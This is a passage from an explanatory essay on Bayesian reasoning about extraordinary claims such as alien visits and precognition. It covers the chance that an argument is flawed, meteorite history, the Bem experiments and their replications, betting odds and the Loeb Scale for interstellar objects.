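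A few days later, a colleague shows the passer-by, who is a physicist, some simple equations that exactly fit all the telescope data on dark energy. He rejects these too, because if they were true, humanity's descendants could use dark energy to support a googolplex of people, and people alive now would be in a position to affect them all. He has already ruled out anyone having that much influence, and he lets that prior outweigh the telescope data.

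His prior rests on an argument that Yudkowsky credits to Hanson. However many people there are, only a handful can decide the fate of all the rest, so the chance of being one of that handful falls as the number of people grows. Yudkowsky thinks some penalty like this is needed. But if he saw the sky open himself, he would ask whether the evidence was weaker than it looked and whether he had worked out the prior badly. A person with accurate priors who gives a specific claim a chance of 1 in 10^100 should almost never meet evidence that favours it by ten billion to one, so meeting such evidence suggests that the prior was wrong.

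Yudkowsky admits that revising a prior in this way breaks the rules of Bayesian updating, but excuses it because people cannot foresee everything their beliefs imply. I think he concedes too much, because the same change in belief follows from Bayes' rule if the original prior includes the chance that the argument behind it was mistaken.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how to include that chance. Their subject was disasters, such as the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth, and the third of them is the same Sandberg who put alien visits at one in a billion. When experts calculate that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance, they have found its probability on the assumption that their argument is sound. If X is the claim and A means that the argument is sound, then:

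P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose, for illustration, that an argument gives some claim a probability of 1 in 10^12. The argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the claim has a probability of 1 in 1,000. Then:

P(X) = 10^-12 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The total is about one in a million, which is a million times the argument's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so the total would be about the same if the argument's figure were 1 in 10^40 or zero.

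Evidence with an illustrative Bayes factor of a billion would raise a prior of 1 in 10^12 to about 0.1%, and a prior of one in a million to about 99.9%. The person who started from one in a million would also raise their probability that the argument is flawed from 0.1% to about 99.9%, assuming a flaw would make the evidence more probable only by making the claim more probable. This person does what Yudkowsky would do if the sky opened, without breaking the rules of Bayesian updating.

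The chance of a flaw is hard to estimate, but it is nowhere near one in a trillion. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers in which journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000. Using a statistical model, the study's researchers estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would have been retracted if every journal had received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so these figures are closer to a minimum. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though such mistakes can kill. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in roughly 11% of the statistical results, though most were mistakes in rounding or copying. Physicists may well be more careful, but their error rate is not nine orders of magnitude lower than these.

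Ord and colleagues also split an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, and multiply the chances that each is good enough. In Sandberg's case against alien visits, the theory is ordinary physics and biology, and the model assumes that old civilisations would spread and that astronomers would notice. If, for illustration, the theory is 99.99% reliable, the model 90% and the calculation 99.9%, the argument has about a 10% chance of failing, nearly all of it because of the model. If we also assume, for illustration, a 1 in 1,000 chance of visits when the argument fails, the overall chance of visits is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred thousand times Sandberg's figure. Sandberg warned that his arguments were debatable, and anyone who uses his number should include that doubt in the calculation.

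Ord and colleagues argue that correcting a flawed estimate as low as 1 in 10^12 will nearly always raise it, because there is almost no room below it. The blogger Scott Alexander gives a second reason in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*: doubt about an argument moves a probability back towards where it stood without the argument. Suppose a computer model gives a politician a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning an election. If the model has a bug, its output is useless, and a reader should go back to what they thought before they saw it, which might be 50%.

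This is also why doubt does not always change the answer. In a fair lottery with a billion players, Bob has a one-in-a-billion chance of winning. The draw may be rigged, but his chance stays the same because nobody has reason to think it is rigged for Bob.

The collider dispute shows how much confidence people put in single arguments. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who studied the danger, spoke at Oxford of a probability of disaster below 1 in 10^40. In an online discussion that Alexander describes, one person offered 1 in 10^25, arguing that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for ages without harm. But a black hole made by a cosmic ray might move fast enough to pass straight through the Earth, while one made in a collider might stay. By Alexander's rule of thumb, someone who is 99% confident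 in an argument can let it lower a probability by a factor of 100 at most.

Mangano and a colleague closed the gap with a separate argument about white dwarf stars. Independent arguments can justify very low probabilities. If two of them each have, say, a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. Physicists can justify an extremely low prior for perpetual motion because many unrelated experiments would all have to be wrong for it to be possible. Nobody has comparable support for claims about the motives of aliens.

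### Why this cannot rescue every odd claim

A believer could try to use the formula to defend any claim, by saying that no argument is perfect and so the claim must have at least a one-in-a-million chance of being true. Yudkowsky has the stranger try this. Yudkowsky agrees that no one could make an astronomical number of statements and be wrong only once, but he points out that human fallibility cannot raise the probability of every statement one might make, because the probabilities would add up to more than 1.

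The trouble lies in P(X | not A), the probability of a particular explanation X if the accepted view A is wrong. If the accepted view of what can be in the sky is wrong, the truth could be alien probes, time travellers, a civilisation under the sea, a fault in a simulated universe, or something nobody has thought of. These explanations must share the probability, so two thousand mutually exclusive ones cannot each have a 1 in 1,000 chance, because the total would be 2. If there were a million equally plausible explanations, each would have a one in a million chance of being true if the accepted view is wrong. If the chance that the accepted view is wrong is, say, 1 in 1,000, the overall probability of each explanation is one in a billion.

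A hypothesis should get a larger share of the probability only if there are specific reasons to favor it. There are some for alien visitation, since there are a great many planets and no law of physics prevents the journey. A detailed story about which star the visitors come from and what they want gets only part of that probability, because it is one of many possible stories.

### Stones from the sky

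Most learned Europeans of the eighteenth century did not believe that stones fell from the sky, for several reasons. Country people had long told of stones that came down with lightning, but the "thunderstones" they kept were often fossils or prehistoric axes. Newton had argued that the planets could move so regularly only if space was nearly empty, and nobody could explain how a rock would form in the air.

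The French Academy of Sciences therefore explained away the evidence that stones fell from the sky. Villagers at Lucé said they had seen a stone land in 1768. Three members of the Academy, including the chemist Antoine Lavoisier, analysed it and decided it was an ordinary rock struck by lightning. In 1790 stones showered down near Barbotan in south-western France, and a local mayor sent in a statement backed by some 300 people. The physicist Pierre Bertholon replied that he pitied a town whose officials would certify a folk tale.

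Opinion had begun to shift before the decisive case. In 1794 Ernst Chladni, a German physicist, collected old reports of fireballs and argued that the stones came from space. In 1802 the English chemist Edward Howard compared stones that had reportedly fallen in Italy, England, India and Bohemia. They resembled one another and contained iron with nickel, which ordinary rocks lack.

On 26 April 1803 about 3,000 stones fell near L'Aigle in Normandy, and the government sent the young physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot to investigate. He began his inquiries well outside the area so he could compare accounts from people who had not talked to each other. People over a wide region had heard explosions. The stones lay in an oval about 10 kilometres long and 4 wide, and they matched each other and the stones from earlier falls. Biot found nothing like them in local mineral collections or foundry waste.

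No one could name an ordinary cause that would scatter thousands of identical foreign stones in an oval on one afternoon, though lightning could explain one odd rock at Lucé and rumour could explain 300 signatures. Biot's physical evidence, which others could check, had made the e in the 1/e limit tiny. French scientists soon accepted that stones fall from the sky, but not all of them accepted Chladni's explanation. Laplace was among those who suspected that the stones came from volcanoes on the Moon.

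Sprites, which are brief reddish flashes high above thunderstorms, are a milder example. Pilots had described lights like them for decades before researchers in Minnesota filmed one by accident in 1989. In a 2025 review, Knuth and colleagues list sprites with ball lightning and earthquake lights, and note that several such phenomena were considered pseudoscience until recently. But scientists had mostly just not looked for sprites. No theory had ruled them out, and in the 1920s the physicist C. T. R. Wilson had predicted electrical discharges above storms.

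### How many rejected claims stayed rejected

People who want scientists to take UFOs seriously often cite the meteorites. Such examples are a selected sample, because historians retell the stories of dismissed claims that proved true and few people remember the claims that failed. In 1775 the Academy that had dismissed the stone of Lucé rightly announced that it would examine no more perpetual-motion machines or proofs that someone had squared the circle. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, and many other scientists reported seeing its effects. Blondlot's team still saw them after an American visitor secretly removed a vital part of the apparatus. In the 1960s respected laboratories studied "polywater", a supposed new form of water that turned out to contain impurities.

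Nobody has a full count of rejected claims, and most probably never reached print. Suppose scientists had rejected 1,000 claims and ten later proved true. A book about those ten would make rejection look like evidence that a claim is true, even though only 1% of the rejected claims were.

Even so, an occasional reversal is enough to discredit the most extreme priors. The record alone could justify a prior of 1 in 10^12 for a typical rejected claim only if it contained about a trillion rejected claims for each one later accepted. The meteorites are much weaker evidence against a moderate prior, such as the illustrative 1 in 10,000 for aliens in the triangle case.

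The reversed claims were about meteorites, sprites and ball lightning, which are all natural. These reversals are a reason to raise the prior for an unknown natural cause (an illustrative 1 in 1,000 in the triangle table), but they give little reason to raise the prior for aliens.

### Counting the prior twice

A sceptic could count the low prior for alien visits twice when judging the triangle sighting. The sceptic might first reason that aliens almost certainly did not fly over that ridge, so agents who describe something like an alien craft must be poor witnesses. The sceptic might then conclude that alien visits are still very improbable, because they were very improbable to begin with and poor witnesses provide little evidence.

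With the illustrative figures used to introduce the 1/e limit (a prior of 1 in 10,000 and one false report in 1,000), the probability of aliens is at most about 9%, which leaves at least a 91% chance that the agents' account is false. That 91% already reflects the low prior. If the sceptic treats it as new evidence that the agents are unreliable and raises their rate of false accounts to, for illustration, 1 in 10, the posterior falls to about 0.1%. The sceptic could then repeat the step, because the agents now seem even less reliable.

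Yudkowsky describes this trap as another way to become a Pascal's Muggle. Someone takes an improbability of, say, one in a million at face value, then doubts every piece of evidence that could have overcome it. In his example, people class themselves with those who are deluded about their own importance, then dismiss all their later reasoning as more delusion.

Laplace's examples of tickets and balls showed that we can reasonably distrust a witness more for some claims than for others. But how much we distrust them has to depend on how often people make that kind of mistake, not on how improbable aliens are. Hartmann took this approach when he compared the Zond IV reports with the real re-entry.

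This mistake is easy to make with official statistics. The 370 cases AARO closed are good evidence about witnesses, because analysts identified what the witnesses had seen, but the 191 reports it archived for lack of data are not. Someone who assumes those 191 were mistakes because aliens are improbable, and then cites all 561 to show how often witnesses are mistaken, has counted the prior twice without mentioning it.

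### Assuming that a theory rules out too much

The other common error is to treat an established theory as if it ruled out more than it does. Newton's laws describe how rocks move through space, but not how many there are. The scholars who rejected reports of stones falling from the sky had a sound theory, but they wrongly assumed that the space between the planets held nothing small.

Lord Kelvin made a similar mistake in the late nineteenth century, when he calculated from the Earth's rate of heat loss that the planet was probably 20 to 40 million years old. His physics of heat was correct, but he assumed that heat could only seep out through solid rock. In fact, rock deep in the Earth flows slowly and carries heat upwards. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, so the geologists who had told him his figure was much too low were right.

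Alexander gives the most extreme case, from an online discussion of creationism. Someone calculated that the proteins of a living cell would come together by chance once in 10^4,478,296 attempts, and concluded that a creator was almost infinitely more probable. The arithmetic may well be right, but biologists do not think cells arose by every protein falling into place at once, so the number is irrelevant to their view.

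Sceptics make this error about the triangle when they say physics rules out alien visitors, because physics is evidence only against the flight the agents reported. Believers make the same error when they say the craft cannot be human because no known aircraft could have done this. Their premise covers only the aircraft they know about.

### How the same evidence can drive people apart

Two people who follow Bayes' rule and agree on all the likelihoods will move in the same direction when they see the same evidence. Jaynes explained in *Probability Theory* why people often disagree about the likelihoods. In his example, a public figure says on television that a common drug is unsafe. Two viewers both begin fairly sure that the drug is safe. One trusts the speaker and changes his mind. The other thinks the speaker would say this whatever the facts were, so he hardly moves. Both viewers have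 learned that this man said the drug was unsafe, but how strongly that counts as evidence depends on how much they trust him.

People can come to disagree about a source because they disagree about the world. Suppose a believer and a sceptic differ only about whether aliens are visiting, and both think a former official is 90% likely to be a reliable source. They agree that a reliable official would certainly report alien craft if there were any, and would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting them if there were none. An unreliable one would have a 20% chance of reporting them either way. The official then reports alien craft. All the figures in the table follow from these illustrative ones.

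| | Believer | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Aliens are visiting, before | 50% | 0.1% |
| Aliens are visiting, after | about 98% | about 4% |
| The official is reliable, before | 90% | 90% |
| The official is reliable, after | about 96% | about 8% |

Both listeners now think alien visits more probable than they did, but the believer trusts the official more and the sceptic trusts him less. Neither has made a mistake. The sceptic would be counting the prior twice only if the new 8% were used to discount the same report again, but it does apply to what the official says next. If he then claims that a colleague lost her job for asking questions, which both listeners had thought 10% likely, the believer will now put the probability at about 92% and the sceptic at about 14%.

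Opinions on the main question can also diverge if people disagree about which answer a piece of evidence supports. Suppose an agency formally denies that a sighting involved aliens, and one person thinks it would issue such a denial 95% of the time if there were no aliens and 50% of the time if there were. A second person thinks the agency ignores ordinary reports and mostly issues denials when it has something to hide, and so puts the figures at 30% and 90%. The denial would lower the first person's probability of aliens from 1% to about 0.5%, and raise the second's from 20% to about 43%. To be consistent, the second person would have had to lower their probability if the agency had stayed silent.

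Jaynes used this account to explain why scientists settle their disagreements faster than political opponents do. Scientists trust their colleagues to be honest and to look for their own errors, he wrote, while the public assumes that news reports are selected to persuade. He added that an experiment turns out to have been wrong only about once a decade. *ed jaynes outta control* (2017), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, calls this belief disturbing, and the error rates that Ord and colleagues collected refute it. Jaynes's explanation can still hold, because it depends on how much scientists trust each other, not on whether they should. But anyone who shared his view of experimental error would underestimate the chance that a respected argument or experiment is flawed, and would set priors that are too extreme.

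Bayes' rule also does not justify every disagreement. According to *polarization and disagreement*, a post on a blog at the University of Munich, background beliefs should affect how people interpret new evidence, but they can have too much influence and prevent a reasonable response. It is hard to tell from outside whether this has happened, but one check is to ask what the person would have thought of the same source if it had reported the opposite. A sceptic who calls the agents' eyesight poor because they did not identify a drone, but would have praised it if they had, has no independent reason to doubt it.

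## How to reason when the prior itself is disputed

Two people can read the agents' account, agree on every likelihood and still disagree about aliens because they started from different priors. The table keeps the Bayes factor at 57 and changes only the prior probability that an alien craft caused the triangle sighting. Both the Bayes factor and the priors are illustrative.

| Prior for aliens (illustrative) | Posterior after the agents' account |
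|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | about 0.0006% |
| 1.3 in 100,000 | about 0.07% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 0.6% |
| 1 in 100 | about 37% |
| 1.7 in 100 | about 50% |

The second row uses the median answer from Hanson's poll, which covered a whole century of sightings, so for a single sighting the figure is closer to an upper limit than an estimate.

The account multiplies everyone's odds by the same 57, so the ratio between a believer's odds and a sceptic's does not change.

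### Reporting the Bayes factor and the break-even prior

An investigator who concludes "probably not aliens" has combined the evidence with a personal prior, and readers cannot separate the two. It is more useful to give the Bayes factor and the prior at which the evidence would make the claim as likely as not:

break-even prior = 1 / (1 + Bayes factor)

For the triangle, the prior needed to reach a 50% posterior is 1/58, or about 1.7%. A reader whose prior is 1 in 10,000 would still be far below 50% after the account, while a reader whose prior is 5% would end up at about 75%. Neither has to accept the investigator's prior, and both can update on later evidence. By the same arithmetic, a posterior of 1% needs a prior of about 1 in 5,650 on these illustrative figures.

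The factor of 57 still depends on priors, because it compares the alien explanation with an average of the four rivals, weighted by their prior probabilities. Suppose someone thinks secret craft cause 10% of such sightings, rather than the 3% in the illustrative table, and reduces the share for error by seven percentage points to compensate. The average likelihood rises, because secret craft are more likely than error to produce accounts like this one, and the Bayes factor falls to about 32. With secret craft at 0.1%, the factor rises to about 83. The break-even prior is about 3% in the first case and 1.2% in the second.

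One remedy is to report a separate factor against each rival, since those factors don't depend on the rivals' priors. But each factor still depends on what the hypotheses predict. If the illustrative likelihood for aliens were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the overall factor would fall to 5.7 and the break-even prior would rise to about 15%. Psychologists argued publicly about this problem in 2011, using real data.

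### Bem's experiments on seeing the future

*Feeling the Future* (Bem, 2011) reported nine experiments, with more than 1,000 participants, that seemed to show precognition, the ability to sense future events. Daryl Bem was a respected psychologist at Cornell University, and a leading journal published the paper.

In the first experiment, 100 people saw two curtains on a computer screen and guessed which one hid a picture. The computer chose the curtain at random only after each guess. When the hidden picture was erotic, people chose correctly 828 times out of 1,560, or 53.1%. Other experiments tested familiar psychological effects in reverse. For example, people remember words better after practising them, and Bem reported that they also remembered words better if they practised them after the memory test. Eight of the nine experiments gave statistically significant results.

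A significance test measures only how surprising the data would be if people were guessing. A Bayes factor also requires the probability of the data if precognition is real, which depends on how strong precognition is supposed to be. The following figures assume that the 1,560 guesses were independent. If precognition means being right exactly 53.1% of the time, the Bayes factor in its favour is about 19, the highest for any single rate. If it means being right 60% of the time, the data are over 200,000 times more probable under guessing. Someone who spreads belief evenly over every rate from 50% to 100% gets a factor of about 1.2, which is almost no evidence.

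### The extreme prior and the reply

In *Why Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data*, Wagenmakers, Wetzels and colleagues (2011) made three arguments against the precognition result, one of which was that precognition has a very low prior, because nobody has proposed a plausible mechanism for it and casinos make money. They calculated that a gambler who could foresee 53.1% of roulette colours, starting with 100 euros and betting 10 at a time, would have a 48.6% chance of reaching a million before going broke. To show how a low prior works, they set the probability of precognition at 10^-20. A Bayes factor of 19 in its favour would raise that only to about 2 × 10^-19.

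Another objection was that Bem's work was partly exploratory. The first experiment also used neutral, negative, positive and romantic pictures, but only the erotic ones gave a result. If the positive pictures had worked instead, Bem might have explained the results differently. People make the same mistake when they list a comet's oddities after looking at it.

They also calculated Bayes factors with a standard test that does not use the 10^-20 prior. Of ten key comparisons, one gave "substantial" evidence for precognition and three gave substantial evidence against it. The other six gave little evidence either way.

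Bem, Utts and Johnson (2011), in *Must Psychologists Change the Way They Analyze Their Data?*, answered that this test contained a second prior that readers might not notice. It assumed that if precognition exists, there is a 57% chance that its effect size is 0.8 or more. Effect size here is a difference measured in standard deviations, and in psychology it is usually 0.2 or 0.3. People would notice precognition as strong as 0.8 without a laboratory. Bem and his co-authors instead assumed a 90% chance that the effect was no larger than 0.5, which gave the nine experiments a combined Bayes factor of 13,669 in favor of precognition. When they kept the general shape of the critics' distribution but narrowed it to fit the same limit, the factor was still 1,964.

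They also calculated how sceptical a reader would have to be to remain about 95% sure that precognition does not exist. Their answer was a prior of 1 in 100 million or less, although with the factor of 13,669 a prior of about 1 in 260,000 would be low enough. The stricter figure assumes that precognition can only help people and never hurt them, which roughly doubles the factor for each of the nine experiments and so multiplies the total by about 512.

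Rouder and Morey, whom Bem and colleagues cite as fellow critics of the first reanalysis, took a middle position. They objected to judging each experiment alone, because several weak results can point the same way. But they also showed that multiplying the factors from the standard test can give a badly wrong answer. In an invented example with four experiments on a real effect, the product favoured no effect by about 10 to 1, while the pooled data favoured the effect by 54 to 1. The first experiment shows roughly how large the effect must be if it exists, and multiplying the original factors ignores this when judging the second.

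Rouder and Morey assumed that the effect was the same size in every experiment, and left out three experiments because it was unclear in which direction precognition should shift the results. They found Bayes factors for precognition of 1.57 for erotic pictures, 3.23 for neutral material and about 40 for other emotional pictures. They thought 40 was noteworthy but far too low to convince a skeptic, since it would only reduce odds of a million to one against precognition to 25,000 to one.

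| Analysis of Bem's data | Bayes factor for precognition | Break-even prior |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment alone, very large effects allowed | 1.6 | 38% |
| Emotional, non-erotic pictures, one effect size throughout | about 40 | 2.4% |
| All nine experiments, mostly small effects, critics' type of distribution | 1,964 | about 1 in 2,000 |
| All nine experiments, mostly small effects, Bem's preferred distribution | 13,669 | about 1 in 13,700 |

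I think Bem and his co-authors were right about effect sizes, since the standard test treated the lack of enormous effects as evidence against precognition. But their Bayes factor of 13,669 is too high. It takes the reported results at face value, and changing the assumed effect size doesn't correct for comparisons that Bem might have dropped if they had failed. Bayesian Spectacles' *Yes, Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data* reprints part of the critics' second reply, in which they say their arguments still hold.

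Wagenmakers and colleagues claimed that their prior of 10^-20 was not closed to evidence. If about 2,000 participants performed as Bem's first group had, they argued, the Bayes factor would be around 10^24 and a sceptic should believe in precognition. The arithmetic is correct, but they added the condition that the experiment be flawless, and nobody can be sure of that to one part in 10^20. If there is, say, a 1 in 1,000 chance that a fault would produce such data, the 1/e limit caps the factor at 1,000 and the posterior at about 10^-17, so no experiment could convince a consistent sceptic with that prior.

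### What the replications settled

Ritchie, Wiseman and French (2012), in *Failing the Future*, repeated the memory experiment three times, with 150 people in all, after registering their plans. All three failed. The list of replications on FORRT's *Feeling the future* page has eight entries, of which seven failed and one had mixed results.

*Feeling the future* (Bem, Tressoldi and colleagues, 2016) nevertheless combined 90 experiments from 33 laboratories and reported a Bayes factor of about five billion in favour of the effect, which would overcome almost any prior that people actually hold. The Center for Open Science's *Bem is Back* (2014), which reviewed the analysis before a journal published it, objected that most of the studies were older than Bem's paper, and that one good preregistered experiment was worth a thousand with selected results. If selection inflated the results of many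 of the studies, combining them only makes the inflated result look more certain.

*Raising the value of research studies in psychological science* (Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues, 2023) reports the best test of Bem's first experiment. Before the test began, a panel of 29 experts, 15 who accepted Bem's interpretation and 14 who did not, agreed on the method. Ten laboratories ran it with outside auditors, and their software sent every guess straight to a public archive. The researchers calculated three Bayes factors, each with a different assumption about the effect, including the one that Bem, Utts and Johnson had proposed. They would declare a result only if all three passed 25 in the same direction and a fourth, non-Bayesian test supported the same conclusion.

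The 2,115 participants made 37,836 guesses about erotic pictures and got 49.89% right. All four tests favoured chance. These data are more than 10^33 times as probable under pure guessing as under Bem's original success rate of 53.1%, so even someone who had been 99.9999% sure of that figure should have given it up. The study could not rule out a much smaller effect. According to Kekecs and colleagues, if the true success rate were 50.2%, the study's procedure would wrongly support chance more than half the time.

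Most of the laboratory heads were firm sceptics, and some parapsychologists hold that an experimenter's attitude can influence the outcome. A believer could use this to explain the failure, but the extra assumption lowers the prior, just as assuming that alien visitors avoid cameras lowers the prior for visitation.

Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues (2025), in *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol*, ran three larger studies with 26,483 participants in total. The first did not find precognition, and participants seemed to do slightly worse than chance. The second tested for this below-chance effect and confirmed it, with 49.65% correct in 127,000 trials. In the third, the rate was 50.07% and the effect was gone. For the second study, the highest Bayes factor that any single success rate could have over chance is about 22, slightly more than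 the 19 for Bem's first experiment. A careful study can therefore produce a Bayes factor of about 20 for an effect that the next study does not find.

Neither side had to concede its prior for this dispute to move forward. Before seeing any data, both sides agreed on a procedure and on what would count as success, and then they collected far more data. Nobody can repeat the triangle sighting, but believers and sceptics could make a similar agreement about a network of cameras.

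### What bets reveal about people's priors

People who disagree can also show how confident they are by betting. Hanson made such a bet in 2021 with Bryan Caplan, a fellow economist who is virtually sure that aliens are not visiting. Hanson paid Caplan $10 immediately. If Caplan ever becomes convinced that aliens have visited during their lifetimes, he owes Hanson $10,000, plus 5% for each year since 2021 (Econlib, 2021).

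Hanson gains on average if the chance of that is more than 0.1%, and Caplan gains if it is less. The bet therefore shows that Hanson's estimate is above 0.1% and Caplan's is below it, but not by how much. It also depends on trust, since Caplan decides whether he has lost. Caplan wrote that Hanson accepted because they are best friends.

In June 2023 a pseudonymous user of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, offered a similar bet to strangers. The user thought the forum's members were overconfident about UFOs, and offered to pay them immediately if they agreed to pay a much larger sum if they lost. Yudkowsky staked $150,000 against the user's $1,000 and limited the bet to objects seen before 19 July 2023. The user wins if, within five years, the forum's members come to think it more likely than not that some UFO cases have an explanation far outside their present view of the world,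 such as aliens, time travellers or the remains of an ancient civilisation.

The break-even probability is 1,000 / 150,000, or about 0.7%. If both parties care only about the average return, the user thinks their chance of winning is above 0.7% and Yudkowsky thinks it is below. Several factors make this inference less certain.

Because the bet has a five-year limit, it depends on when evidence appears as well as on whether aliens are responsible. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that aliens cause some sightings, but only a 10% chance that proof would appear by 2028 if they do. That person would have a 0.5% chance of winning, which makes the bet a bad one. One forum member made this point, putting the chance that one of the strange explanations was true above 0.5% but the chance of significant evidence within five years much lower.

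The user also had to trust strangers to pay. If there was an 80% chance of collecting, the break-even probability rises from 0.67% to 0.83%, and if the $1,000 could also have earned 5% a year elsewhere, it rises to about 1.1%. Yudkowsky, on the other side of the bet, said $150,000 was as much as he cared to risk at his level of wealth.

Small stakes in a bet make it hard to express a very low probability. A sceptic who puts the chance at one in a million and will risk at most $150,000 could fairly ask for only 15 cents in return, which is not worth the trouble. Another member offered odds of 50 to 1 while believing the true odds were over 1,000 to 1, because he did not want to risk more than he could bear to lose. Someone can also pay $1,000 partly for the pleasure of making a point.

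Hanson takes betting odds more literally. On Overcoming Bias he lists bookmakers' odds of 20 to 1 and 100 to 1 on the discovery of alien life anywhere within a year, together with the 150 to 1 bets on UFOs, and says they fit his own estimate of over 1% much better than his poll's median. A commenter replied, correctly, that bookmakers offer whatever odds attract enthusiasts without risking a huge payout, and do not try to measure tiny chances. Betting markets also have trouble pushing prices much below 1%, because a person who bets against a near-impossible event ties up a lot of money for a very small gain. Odds of 100 to 1 could therefore reflect a true probability of 1 in 100 or one far smaller.

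### A limit on how often you should expect to change your mind

The LessWrong bet pays out when people's opinions change, whether or not aliens exist. A sceptic therefore needs to know how often to expect a low probability to rise. Someone who now thinks a claim is 0.5% likely should think there is at most a 1% chance that they will ever consider it 50% likely.

Suppose 10,000 separate claims each have a probability of 0.5%. If those probabilities are accurate, 50 of the claims are true. Now suppose we follow the evidence on each claim and set it aside the first time its probability reaches 50%. If these later probabilities are also accurate, at least half of the claims set aside are true. Since only 50 claims are true, at most 100 can be set aside, which is 1% of the original 10,000. This limit holds whatever happens to a claim's probability afterward.

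In general, if p is the present probability and x is a higher one:

chance of ever reaching x ≤ p / x

The rule assumes that the person will update by Bayes' rule and will not be drugged, brainwashed or forgetful. It reaches its limit only if the probability of every false claim falls to zero and every claim set aside had a probability of exactly x when it was set aside. If evidence usually moved the probability straight to near-certainty, the chance of a rise from 0.5% to x would be close to 0.5%.

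This matters for anyone who offers 150 to 1. A sceptic at 0.5% might expect to win easily, but the rule allows up to a 1% chance that opinion will reach 50%. At 1%, the average loss on a $150,000 stake would be $1,500, more than the $1,000 received. To be safe on this argument alone, the sceptic's probability should be no higher than about 0.33%. (This treats the sceptic's own future opinion as a stand-in for the forum's.)

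The rule also applies to believers. Someone who puts alien visits at 5% but sees a 40% chance that coming government disclosures will raise that to at least 50% is being inconsistent, because the rule limits that chance to 10%. They should either raise the 5% now or expect less from the disclosures. In the triangle case, someone with the illustrative prior of 1 in 10,000 should expect the evidence to raise the probability of aliens to 50% in no more than one such sighting in 5,000. If it happened more often, either the prior was too low or the person was overrating the evidence.

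### Acting on an anomaly without believing the exotic explanation

People who cannot agree on a prior may still agree on what to do next, because a test that takes few resources can be worthwhile even if an exotic explanation is very improbable. Astronomers must decide whether to run such tests on interstellar objects, which pass through the Solar System only once.

In *The Loeb Scale*, Eldadi, Tenenbaum and Loeb (2025) proposed ranking interstellar objects from 0 to 10, modelled on the Torino Scale for asteroids that might hit the Earth. Levels 0 and 1 are for ordinary objects, and levels 2 and 3 for increasingly odd ones. At level 4, an object has features that might weakly suggest technology, and astronomers should observe it more intensively. Levels 5 to 7 are for suspected technology, and levels 8 to 10 for confirmed technology, depending on whether it will hit the Earth and how badly.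 Eldadi and colleagues placed the first known interstellar object, ʻOumuamua, at level 4 and the second, the comet Borisov, at 0. They also put 3I/ATLAS at 4, although Loeb and his co-authors on another paper thought it was by far most likely natural. Eldadi and colleagues expect the new Vera C. Rubin Observatory to find perhaps one interstellar object every few months, so astronomers will need some way to choose which to study closely.

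A high level on the Loeb Scale does not mean a high probability of aliens. *Evolving the Loeb Scale* (Trivedi and Loeb, 2025) gives a formula for the levels. It scores features such as acceleration, spectrum, shape and path from 0 to 1, then adds the scores with adjustable weights and a bonus when several features are unusual together. A total of about 0.6 means level 4. The formula measures how unusual an object would be if it were natural. It does not estimate how probable the same features would be for a spacecraft, so it supplies at most one of the two probabilities in a Bayes factor, and it contains no prior. Its zero point is also doubtful, since a comet with a typical acceleration scores about 0.5 for that feature.

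Szocik and Loeb accept that the levels are not probabilities. They argue that astronomers should decide whether to observe an object by asking whether new data could separate the competing explanations, and whether the answer would be worth the cost. Doctors could see that handwashing saved mothers' lives before germ theory explained why. Extra observations of Borisov revealed an unusual amount of carbon monoxide, which was useful to know even though nobody thought Borisov was a machine. Special attention should end when a natural explanation is adequate or more data are unlikely to help.

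Suppose a night on a large telescope normally produces 1 unit of science. Spending the night on an odd object instead has a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing an artefact, worth 5,000 units, and a 40% chance of a finding about comets, worth 2 units. The expected benefits are 0.5 and 0.8 units, so the night is justified only if both are counted.

Some people would object that finding aliens has almost unlimited value. If it were worth a million units instead of 5,000, the same 1 in 10,000 chance would justify a hundred nights on every odd comet. But other searches for aliens compete for that time, and some cost less for the same chance of success. Wright lists practical tests for choosing among them, including cost, sensitivity and whether the data would be useful for other astronomy. Searching data that astronomers have already collected costs relatively little.

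Szocik and Loeb warn that if the public reads a level on the scale as the likelihood of aliens, this could cause false alarms and damage the field's reputation. I think this is a serious problem for the scale, because level 4's name includes "potential technosignature" and newspapers will not print the caveat in their headlines. A plain list of the observations needed would serve astronomers about as well.

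Hanson scales research spending on UFOs in proportion to the probability that at least one sighting is truly incredible. Respondents to his poll thought that if people knew this to be true, spending about $1.2 trillion a year on research would make sense. Multiplying that amount by the respondents' median probability gives about $15 million a year, while his own figure of over 1% gives more than $12 billion. But useful spending need not rise in proportion to the probability. The first few million dollars might buy cameras that could answer much of the question, after which another billion might add little.

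Szocik and Loeb exclude UAP from their argument because the sources of error and the social setting are different. For example, an interstellar object can be observed for months, while the triangle was gone in seconds. The records and the agents' memories might still disappear, so investigators could save any radar recordings from that day, interview the witnesses separately, and fly a drone of known size over the same ridge to see how well the agents judge its distance. These steps would help to separate error (illustrative posterior 54%) from a secret craft (34%), and an unidentified drone near federal agents is a security problem in any case. The steps would be worth taking whether the prior for aliens was 1 in 10 million or 1 in 100.
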